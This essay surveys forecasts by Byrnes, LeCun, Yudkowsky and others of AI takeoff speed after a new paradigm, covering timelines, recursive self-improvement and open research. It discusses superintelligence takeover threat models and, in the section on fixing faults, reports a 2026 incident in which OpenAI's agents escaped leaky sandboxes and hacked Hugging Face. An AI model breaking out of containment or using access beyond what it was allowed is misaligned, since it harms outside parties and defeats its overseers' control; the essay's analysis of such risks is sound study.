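# How researchers who say AI needs a new paradigm expect the transition to unfold

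## The shared premise and what takeoff means

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting the next fragment of text in huge collections of human writing. Many of the people who build them expect that more computing power and training will turn them into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

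A minority of researchers thinks language models lack some capability or learning method that human-level AI needs, and that supplying this missing ingredient will take a new paradigm. A new paradigm here means a way of building AI different enough from today's that trends in language models may not apply to it. It is hard to say how small this minority is. One member, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. Part of his evidence was that he had to scroll past twenty posts on a specialist forum to find one that neither assumed this nor dealt with today's models.

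People who share the premise disagree about what happens next. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects gradual progress across many laboratories. Byrnes expects a method to go from something almost nobody takes seriously to superintelligence within about two years.

### What might be missing

LeCun's best-known candidate is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. His proposed design is called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that a JEPA system compresses what it observes into a more abstract state, discarding detail that doesn't matter, instead of trying to predict every word or pixel. It might predict that a dropped cup will hit the floor without predicting the position of each shard.

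Others point to continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use and retain what is learned, as people do. A language model finishes its training before release. After that it can consult notes, but what it works out in use doesn't change the model itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks gaps like this explain why firms outside software have got so little out of AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he dismissed the usual explanation, that new technology spreads slowly, as "cope".

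A third candidate is planning, which means splitting a large goal into nested smaller ones and staying on course for months. Byrnes has a test that covers this, in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human intervention. He thinks language models will never be able to do this, although people can.

But he thinks AI lacks something more basic than any particular skill. He holds that the human cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which lets the same brain design take up farming, physics or piloting a robot, and that nobody has yet worked out what that algorithm is. Language models, by contrast, get most of their power from imitating human text.

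These candidates overlap, since a machine that ran the brain's algorithm would presumably also have a world model and learn on the job. But they have different implications for speed, because separate parts can arrive one at a time, each useful by itself, while a single algorithm might bring everything at once. They also differ in what could refute them. A good enough benchmark result would refute the claim that models can't plan, because that claim is about behaviour, but a claim about where models' abilities come from is compatible with many good results.

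### Three questions the premise leaves open

If the premise is true, Byrnes expects somebody to find the missing ingredient in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he adds that nobody knows. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The design behind language models is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years off. For an advance as big as deep learning, the broader technique underneath, he gets sixteen. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance of waiting longer than another t years is T/(T + t). That gives a 25% chance of an advance within T/3 years, which is three years for the smaller kind and about five for the larger. The rule doesn't factor in current research, so it's a starting guess at best, but it is enough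 to show that the wait need not be long even if language models won't get there.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of limited effect to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The question is how long this would take once a new paradigm is discovered. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, separates takeoff speed from timelines, meaning how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. A takeoff is gradual if it takes years and passes through useful intermediate systems that the world can see and react to. It is sharp if it takes about two years or less, with few or no such systems.

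Researchers also disagree about how many groups will have the method during the transition. Byrnes expects a small group to get there first. Once the method is public, he thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence, because he estimates that it would need very little computing power. LeCun expects the knowledge to be publicly available throughout. A given lead covers a larger share of a faster takeoff, so six months would be a quarter of a two-year takeoff but one-twentieth of a ten-year one.

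The wait for a new paradigm and the speed of takeoff are separate questions, but people often confuse them, usually by hearing "decades away" as "slow". Byrnes's ranges illustrate the difference. If the decisive idea starts to work in 2048, at the late end of his forecast, and takeoff lasts two years, at the slow end of his range, superintelligence arrives in 2050. Sceptics of language models would have seemed right for more than twenty years, and even in 2047 the world would have seen little sign of superintelligence. If the discovery instead comes in 2028 and takeoff lasts fifteen years, superintelligence arrives in 2043, seven years earlier and with far more warning.

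A long wait for a new paradigm could even make the takeoff sharper. The chips that companies build for language models in the meantime may create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that a new method could use as soon as someone discovers it.

### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using economic growth to judge the speed of a takeoff. His definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in a historical study for the research group AI Impacts, counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval without modern parallel. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because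 he thinks early, inefficient or incomplete forms of powerful AI will already be useful.

Kokotajlo checked whether the world economy had ever broken this pattern by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A sharp takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be nearly unprecedented. However, the early figures are sparse, and the record offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the next change to be as large as the start of farming.

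World output is a flawed measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI can improve steadily yet barely affect world output until it is close to transforming everything. For example, suppose AI initially accounts for 2% of output and its output grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Total output goes from 100 to about 121 in the first year and to about 304 in the second. Because output more than doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling beforehand, this counts as fast under Christiano's test, even though AI's own growth rate never changed. If developers don't release their systems before superintelligence, as Byrnes expects, output wouldn't reflect AI's progress at all until afterwards.

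Byrnes instead measures the technology's progress, from when the new method still seems irrelevant to AGI until it reaches superintelligence. He estimates that this will take between zero and two years. Zero would mean that a single training run passes both points, perhaps in the same week. He compares the method at the starting point to probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that most people ignore although it has a few benchmark wins, some niche commercial uses and some enthusiasts. At the end point, the AI must be able to learn any subject faster and more deeply than any person, but it doesn't have to know everything already.

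This measure is closer than world output to what people worry about, but its starting point depends on when people notice the new method. Byrnes says a new method will struggle to get noticed until it does things that language models can't. Every improvement in language models therefore makes getting noticed harder. The same research, going at the same pace, would look irrelevant for longer and then seem to take off faster. Part of the sharpness in a forecast measured this way could come from how capable language models are. The takeoff could still do harm, because people who haven't noticed the new method won't be preparing for it.

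The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered something more like a model than a stopwatch in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, wrote it as an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power, O, is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, whether by human researchers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, the rate of improvement falls to two-thirds of what it was.

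In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, so each gain helps to produce the next and O depends on I. Benthall set O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, because the easy improvements are made first, the growth rate approaches a constant, so growth becomes linear and there is no intelligence explosion. The formula doesn't establish which case holds, and as Benthall noted, Bostrom gave no units for any of the quantities, so it can't be used to calculate a date.

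It is useful for separating two routes to a sharp takeoff, which is how Byrnes uses it. People who expect language models to take off quickly generally think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated research will make optimization power rise faster still. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right paradigm, from the first impressive result through to superintelligence. He therefore expects a sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, which would only shorten the last part of it. An argument that AI can't usefully improve AI would weaken the automated-research forecast far more than his.

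Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Byrnes's two years are moderate on that scale.

### Where the premise stands in late 2026

Progress over the past year has counted against predictions that language models would stall. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three and a half hours. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons beyond that.

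ARC-AGI-3 is in some ways more awkward for the premise, because it consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. A believer in continual learning can say the 37-point gap shows that Astra needed outside help with something people do in their heads. The obvious reply is that the added software was enough for a nearly perfect score.

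Commenters on Byrnes's post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* had the same disagreement. One argued that a system is learning continually if it can acquire new knowledge and skills by any means, and cited February 2026 work by the company Sakana on instantly updating a language model from a document.

Byrnes has partly revised his position. In February 2026 Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked him about METR's figures, which then stood at around fourteen hours. Byrnes replied that he had never held a strong view on how far the models would get, but that if forced to guess beforehand he would probably have guessed too low. He used to say that language models would plateau, but now thinks this was never the right term, because it implies that they stop improving at everything, and chess engines, for example, keep getting better at chess. He claims that language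 models will never match a human brain on particular kinds of ability, and that they struggle more the further a task lies from their training data. He still gives the same explanation for this, in a 2026 post titled *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward).

The correction is fair, but it makes the premise harder to test. Unless sceptics name the disputed axes in advance, they can say that almost any new result falls on an axis they never disputed. Byrnes did name one, building a billion-dollar company with no human help, and a sixteen-hour task is still far short of that.

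## LeCun: several missing parts, found gradually and in the open

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He left Meta after twelve years to build the kind of system he thinks will succeed where language models can't. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but he rejects the idea that somebody will discover a secret, switch on a machine and have human-level AI. "It's not going to be an event," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in a March 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. "It's going to be gradual progress."

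### Four missing abilities

LeCun told Fridman that intelligent behaviour depends on persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that language models have these abilities only in a primitive form, if at all. He gave the same list in a July 2025 talk, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises.

LeCun's argument about the physical world starts by comparing how much data a child and a language model take in. A large language model in 2024 was trained on roughly 10^13 tokens (word fragments). At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, for a total of around 10^15 bytes. The child has therefore taken in about 50 times as much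 data as the model, nearly all of it without language. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still making this comparison in Paris in July 2026.

Two problems weaken the comparison. *Highlights* cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is ten times lower, which would cut the child's lead to about fivefold. What a child sees also changes little from one moment to the next, so the raw byte count overstates how much there is to learn. A weaker version of LeCun's point holds up better, that children learn a great deal about gravity and solid objects that people rarely write down.

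Persistent memory means storing experience and calling it up later, so it overlaps with the continual learning that other sceptics stress.

LeCun's argument about reasoning has held up least well. He complained in 2024 that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or unanswerable, while people think longer about harder problems. Current models write out long working before they answer, so they use more computation on harder questions. He updated the argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive. He accepts that some systems built on language models search for answers by generating many candidate sequences and having a second network pick the best. He calls this very primitive, because the search runs through text when it should run through an abstract model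 of the problem. This complaint is harder to test, because a right answer doesn't show whether the method that produced it was crude or good.

LeCun usually illustrates planning with a trip from his New York office to Paris. He has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from his chair. These steps break down further, eventually into muscle movements lasting milliseconds. Nobody could plan the whole trip at that level, partly because nobody knows in advance how long the taxi will take. People plan coarsely, start moving and fill in the details as they go. LeCun says no one knows how to train a machine to learn the right levels of detail for such plans.

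### Why he expects separate advances

LeCun's proposed design, JEPA, came out of a failed approach. For about ten years, his group at Meta tried to teach machines how the world works by having them predict the next frames of a video. Predicting what comes next works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next word. There is no workable way to do this for every possible next frame. When a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that a wall is coming, but it can't predict what painting hangs there or what the carpet looks like.

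His answer was to stop predicting the carpet. He compares this to astronomy, where the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky was very hard to describe until people pictured the Earth and the planets all circling the Sun, a representation that made the motion easy to predict.

A system of this kind has an encoder, Enc, which turns an observation x into a compressed representation s. It also has a predictor, Pred, which takes that representation and a possible action a, and estimates the next state:

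s(t) = Enc(x(t))

ŝ(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

Training adjusts both so that the estimate ŝ(t+1) comes close to Enc(x(t+1)), the representation of what happened next. This can fail if the encoder gives the same output for every input, because every prediction is then perfect but the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is itself a research problem.

To plan, the system looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If C measures the distance from the goal, it has to

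choose a(1), …, a(T) to minimise C(ŝ(T+1)).

Even with a good world model, searching through every possible sequence of actions is impractical. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10^20 sequences, and a trip to Paris has far more than twenty steps. The system therefore needs several levels of representation, with coarse ones for distant events and detailed ones for the next few seconds. LeCun told Fridman that these levels won't emerge by themselves and will need an architecture built for them. The system also needs memory, and researchers then have to get all the components working together. LeCun expects the field to run into problems along the way that nobody has noticed yet.

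This is a good argument that the work will take a while, but the parts may not arrive at an even pace, because they depend on each other. Planning needs a world model to search through, and according to LeCun, so does reasoning. He told Manyika that he had concentrated on video because he believes "if we can do video, we can do everything". If he is right, most of the other advances depend on this one, and several could follow it quickly.

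### A cat before a person

LeCun expects the first complete systems to have all the characteristics of human-level intelligence, but at a much lower level, "as smart as a cat" or perhaps a parrot. Researchers would then make them smarter step by step, adding guardrails as they went. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which would mean 2034 at the earliest.

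He was less specific in the 2026 conversation, saying that machines will match people "at some point in the future", after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". This is compatible with his earlier statement, but harder to refute because it gives no date. Neither statement puts him far from Byrnes, whose guess of 5 to 25 years for the discovery covers much of the same period. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about what happens after the discovery.

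Another of LeCun's claims is in some tension with gradual progress. In December 2025 he argued on a podcast that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, according to the show notes for The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). Getting from dog-level to human-level intelligence would then be easier, although that is when AI would begin to transform the economy. Byrnes similarly thinks most of the work comes before a method looks relevant to AGI. LeCun could answer that the easier part might still be slow, and that a machine with a dog's grasp of the physical world would be conspicuous enough to warn everyone. Byrnes, by contrast, expects almost no warning. But the warning LeCun could point to would come only if developers built a dog-level system before moving on to a human-level one.

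LeCun also thought in 2024 that hardware would slow progress. He estimated that matching a human brain would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and that hardware might not reach that level for a couple of decades. *Highlights* compares this with an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough. On paper, one Nvidia H100 processor can do about four times that. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, and hardware slows the takeoff only if the true requirement is near LeCun's estimate.

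*Highlights* regrets that LeCun didn't explain why he rules out recursive self-improvement. He came closer to an explanation in 2026. He expects AI to remain a tool for a long time, with human scientists directing it like a staff of diligent research assistants. When Manyika asked whether people should eventually "hire" the best AI systems and get out of their way, LeCun replied that this makes sense only if the main ideas are already known, and he thinks they aren't. This is a reason to doubt that language models will automate the research needed to replace them. It doesn't apply to a later machine built on the missing ideas, whose self-improvement would matter most.

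### AMI Labs in 2026

LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). In March 2026 the company raised 890 million euros, Europe's largest seed round to that point, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. In an April lecture, he dismissed competitors' bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

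AMI Labs says on its website that it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. LeCun gave Fridman the same list, except for safety. The company wants to apply these systems in industrial process control, robotics, healthcare and wearable devices, among other fields, but gives no dates. The trade publication VKTR described it as having no product and a research timeline "measured in years".

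AMI Labs also promises to work with academic researchers through "open publications and open source". LeCun has a personal reason to keep that promise, since talk of restricting publications at Meta helped drive him out, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts. The company's researchers have begun to share results. LpWorldModel, one project that French Tech Journal covered, found that a JEPA model with a sparse internal representation, in which most entries are zero, can leave less of the complexity to the predictor.

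A company loses little by publishing results like this, because nobody can sell much based on them yet. Openness will be tested if AMI Labs builds a world model that clearly beats everyone else's. LeCun told Manyika that publication is most useful for basic research, and that a company close to a product has reason to keep the details secret to stay ahead. This implies that companies will probably share less as a method becomes valuable, which is about when a takeoff would begin.

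### The argument for open research

LeCun told Manyika that human-level AI is still an unsolved scientific question and that "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas", so he thinks the whole research community will have to take part. He says a team of ten people solving it in secret within a few years happens only "in bad sci-fi movies". He also thinks secrecy makes research worse, because outsiders can't catch a group's mistakes and good scientists don't want jobs where they can't publish.

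If one group does find something, he expects others to have it soon. He gave Fridman the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he said others reproduced within three months without particularly detailed information. Knowing that something can be done makes it worth funding, and employees take what they know from one company to the next.

LeCun concludes that no group will get far ahead, because the others keep catching up. He expects many groups to have capable systems, so if one system goes rogue, the other groups can use theirs against it. He also expects developers to notice faults and fix them. He compares this to the jet engine, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without anyone first discovering a general principle of engine safety.

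LeCun also makes a political argument for open AI, which could hold even if openness made the takeoff faster. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. If people get most of their information through AI assistants, he doesn't want a few companies to control those assistants. He is backing Tapestry, a project to bring together a worldwide consortium to train a shared frontier model, from which countries and companies can build their own versions. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, introduced the project alongside LeCun's speech at the UN's Open Source Week.

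### Does openness make a takeoff gradual?

LeCun's forecast combines slow discovery, wide sharing and slow effects. Openness clearly helps with sharing, but it doesn't help with either kind of slowness.

LeCun argues that openness speeds up discovery. He credits open-source software with speeding up AI "in unimaginable ways" and warns that the more secretive researchers become, the more they slow themselves down. If AMI Labs publishes its work and the community responds as he hopes, researchers should find the missing parts sooner. He expects a long wait only because the science is difficult.

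The best evidence against LeCun's view of the effects is his own account of how deep learning spread. He told Manyika that once researchers had published the first good results from deep learning in speech recognition, neural networks took only a year and a half to take over on practically all mobile phones. Image recognition made the same switch within months in 2013, and automatic emergency braking reached cars within a few years. He also says that a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and that deep learning was one of the slow ones. In his account, few people cared about neural networks for a long time, and then adoption was very rapid.

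Byrnes could cite the same episode to support his own forecast, but it wouldn't prove much, because it shows rapid adoption and not a rapid rise in ability. Phones got better speech recognisers, which didn't go on to outdo people at everything else. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that a published method will take many years to have an effect, at least where people already have the hardware to run it.

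In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes treats open publication as part of the danger. He thinks progress towards AGI depends mostly on researchers who experiment with toy models and post the results online, which fairly describes what AMI Labs has started doing. Once word got out about a working method, tens of thousands of actors could use it, which he thinks would make the takeoff even sharper. A ban on closed-source AI would have the same effect. The only deliberate slowdown he can imagine requires excellent secrecy and one group far ahead of the rest that uses its lead for testing, and even that would realistically gain only months.

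Much of this dispute is about cost. If LeCun's hardware estimate is right and a human-level system needs 100,000 GPUs, publishing the method would be of little use to most groups, because they couldn't afford to run it. Control would fall to a few rich companies, which is the outcome he most wants to avoid. If one GPU is enough, openness would spread the method widely, but it would also let thousands of groups improve it at once. His forecast works best somewhere between these cases, with a method that is cheap enough for many groups to run but hard enough to improve that nobody can race ahead. Such a method could exist, but publishing papers won't determine whether it does.

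The claim that nobody will get far ahead also depends on how fast takeoff is. Rivals who need three months to copy a breakthrough, as LeCun says they did with AlphaGo, would fall only slightly behind in a ten-year takeoff. If a single training run went all the way to superintelligence, which Byrnes doesn't rule out, they would be far too late. LeCun's AI police need to be roughly as capable as the system they are policing. They will be if progress is gradual, so he can't use them as a reason to expect gradual progress.

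A secretive group could also read everyone else's papers, wait until the open community had found most of the parts, then add the last one and tell nobody. LeCun makes a strong case that ten people can't solve the whole problem by themselves, but this group would only have to find the last part. His observation that companies stop publishing as they approach a product makes this scenario more plausible.

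Events in 2026 provide some evidence on LeCun's claim that developers will fix faults as they appear. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in one of several such incidents this year. LeCun told a reporter that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents did what their developers had asked, and that the sandboxes that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable.

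He may well be right about the cause, and engineers can fix a bad sandbox. But one of the world's leading AI companies failed to prevent an avoidable accident that harmed an outside company. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers could run them to destruction on the ground and change the design before anyone flew. A sandbox is supposed to let AI developers find and fix faults in the same way, but this one failed to contain the system being tested.

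LeCun's longer-term remedy is to replace the design. He agrees that language models aren't controllable, and in a 2025 Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design instead of through fine-tuning. Developers would add guardrails to C in the planning formula above, so that the system rejects a plan that harms people even if the plan would reach the goal. LeCun admits that some guardrails will be wrong and that developers will have to correct them after the system does something unexpected. They should have the chance to do so with a machine as clever as a cat, so his case for correcting mistakes along the way depends on the machine staying at that level for a good while.

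## Yudkowsky: general intelligence that appears past a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thinks machines may not stay at about the level of a cat for the long period that LeCun's approach to safety requires. Since 2008 he has argued that general intelligence, the kind that carries over to subjects far from those that shaped it, can appear abruptly once a design passes some threshold. His main evidence is that this seems to have happened in our ancestors.

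### Apes and rockets

In an online debate with Christiano about takeoff, Yudkowsky asked why there were no chimpanzees whose spaceships got a tenth of the way to the Moon (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Chimpanzees and humans diverged only a few million years ago, share 95% of their genome by Yudkowsky's figure, and have brains with the same main parts. If small biological differences produced only small differences in ability, chimpanzees should have achieved some fraction of what humans have.

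Natural selection favoured human ancestors who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another. The brains they passed on could later manage metallurgy and nuclear physics too, and even build spaceships, which selection had never favoured anyone for doing. Selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so Yudkowsky infers that some fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up many subjects at once. If such changes exist, AI researchers could hit on one too, and their earlier systems might give little sign that it was close.

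Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Surprised by Brains*, a post for his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. (MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, "foom" being slang for an AI's sudden rise.) In it, two observers who have never seen an intelligence discuss the first hominids. The Skeptic says that chimpanzees will surely be 95% as good as hominids at trading ideas. The Believer can't say why this is wrong but offers several guesses, including that "a single missing gear" might make the difference between walking and flying.

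The dialogue is persuasive largely because the reader knows which speaker was right. When a commenter called it a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed, and said that if it proved anything the debate would already be over. He wanted to weaken the feeling that so large a change is absurd. Another commenter replied, fairly, that a single story can make radical change look possible without making it probable.

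### Two different thresholds

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated thresholds with a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, a starting population of N(0) neutrons becomes, after n rounds,

N(n) = N(0) × k^n.

If k is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds, but if k is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. Adding a few bricks of uranium can move the pile from the first condition to the second, although the uranium behaves as before. The same arithmetic would apply to AI that improves AI if each gain led to more than one further gain of the same size. Whether gains would multiply this way is a separate dispute, about how much more intelligence AI can produce by using the intelligence it already has.

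The first pile to pass the threshold, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, and the physicist Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. They had time because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky tells the story to show how much depended on Fermi understanding his materials, but it also shows that passing a threshold doesn't determine how fast growth is afterward. If each round of AI improvement needed a new chip factory, people could still have years to react after AI passed the threshold.

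Yudkowsky expects quicker rounds of self-improvement, because an AI could rewrite its own software or get hold of existing computers. Even so, in 2013 he thought that once sustained self-improvement began, reaching superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years.

Apes didn't redesign their own brains, so they are poor evidence about this kind of feedback. The ape argument is relevant to a different idea, that the design of a mind can pass a threshold beyond which it can handle far more subjects. Someone could accept that argument in full and still expect self-improvement to be slow, but Yudkowsky tends to combine the two ideas. In 2021 he described the system that ends the world as the first to scale with computing power, "and/or" the first to reach "the real core of generality", and/or the first whose improvements multiply.

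### Bigger brains or better ones?

A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If the extra size explains why humans are more intelligent, AI might need only larger models, but if better algorithms explain it, AI might need a new idea.

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued firmly that human intelligence required better algorithms, not just a larger brain. Evolution can change an organ's size quickly when that is an advantage, so he thought that if enlarging the brain of Australopithecus, an ape-like ancestor, had been enough, humans would probably have taken much less time to evolve.

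He also thought that larger brains and better brain design had promoted each other. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favor the saving and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew, so better design must have made additional brain tissue worth the energy it used. Economists call this kind of result the Jevons paradox, as when more efficient lighting leads people to spend more on lighting in total. For AI, it suggests that a better learning method might also get more out of each added chip.

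Yudkowsky's emphasis had shifted by 2025, when he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They note that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in some of their wiring and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but say that the main difference in gross anatomy is size, and that people are basically running a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware.

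Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures fit the 2013 view better. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is about 1,200 times as many, or slightly more than five successive fourfold enlargements. Yet they say that advances so far haven't taken AI "all the way". The comparison is crude because parameters aren't brain tissue, but anyone who credits size alone still has to explain why five enlargements on the ape-to-human scale haven't been enough.

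Comparing people with apes also doesn't show how much more general than people a mind could be. Yudkowsky doubts the idea in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, and so has no generality left to gain. Many people try and fail to understand linear algebra, so generality evidently comes in degrees. Most people also can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that the human design is far from the best possible.

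The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* draws the opposite lesson from biology. It argues that a vastly better design than the brain is unlikely, because evolution worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar general solutions in several distant lineages. This is some evidence against a large jump beyond human intelligence, but it is weaker because all those lineages' brains are made of neurons.

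### Hanson's answer: culture

Hanson thinks Yudkowsky credits the brain with what culture achieved. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary of their second debate, Hanson (2011) says the key question is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He expects very few big ones, because studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Intelligence covers such a wide range of tasks that he sees no reason to expect it to be an exception.

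Hanson thinks people pulled ahead because they could accumulate discoveries. Language made culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wide ranges gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support of this kind. So Hanson also believes in a threshold, but he thinks our ancestors crossed it by getting better at sharing what they knew, with no great change in how each of them thought.

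Hanson's best evidence is that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but didn't immediately make it larger. Farming and industry did the same, and he concludes that all three changes were mainly better ways of spreading innovations.

Yudkowsky had also argued that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't either, and that nobody has reason to think these people lack some special architecture. He said chimpanzees are clever enough for simpler jobs but, like most animals, won't take orders. The point about IQ is a good one, but the point about orders is weak because even an obedient chimpanzee couldn't do algebra.

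Yudkowsky's 2013 report presents the dispute over culture as a series of objections and replies. He says culture and intelligence depend on each other, so nobody can credit either one with the whole result. Even if chimpanzees could send skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

Yudkowsky grants that learning to share knowledge might have been a one-time gain. But he argues that people share knowledge so slowly that they may be barely past that threshold, whereas AIs could copy themselves and pass whole skills to each other. A further objection is that going from no sharing to 1% might be worth more than going from 1% to 99%. He replies that the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than writing or speech, although it only improved on sharing that people already did.

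The anthropologist Joseph Henrich complicates both accounts. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports his view that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, and that natural selection favoured the capacity for culture directly, not as a by-product of intelligence. Childhood grew longer, which kept the brain easy to rewire while children learned from their elders. If he is right, Hanson has correctly identified the human advantage, but people needed altered brains to get it. The change also looks less like a lucky improvement in brain design, because selection had favoured the relevant ability for a very long time.

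The historical record supports Hanson on one point. People with roughly modern bodies appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, the human brain produced nothing that would have alarmed an observer.

But this doesn't mean that AI takeoff will be slow. The delay came from people having to build a culture from almost nothing, and a machine that learned as people do could start by reading ours. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more cautiously that, because AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, neither is guaranteed to be a threshold for AI as it may have been for people.

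Hanson raised another objection in 2008, similar to LeCun's argument about copying. Chimpanzees couldn't borrow the genes behind a better brain, so the first species to have one kept the advantage. People can imitate each other, which has always limited how far an inventor gets ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install an improved cortical algorithm. That is true, but another AI might be able to, and Hanson asked why one AI's innovation wouldn't soon spread to the rest. The ape comparison doesn't resolve this question, because the barrier to copying among apes was biological.

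### Christiano's answer: evolution had other aims

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano's reply doesn't depend on what changed in the brain. It comes from a 2018 essay that he and Yudkowsky went through in their chat.

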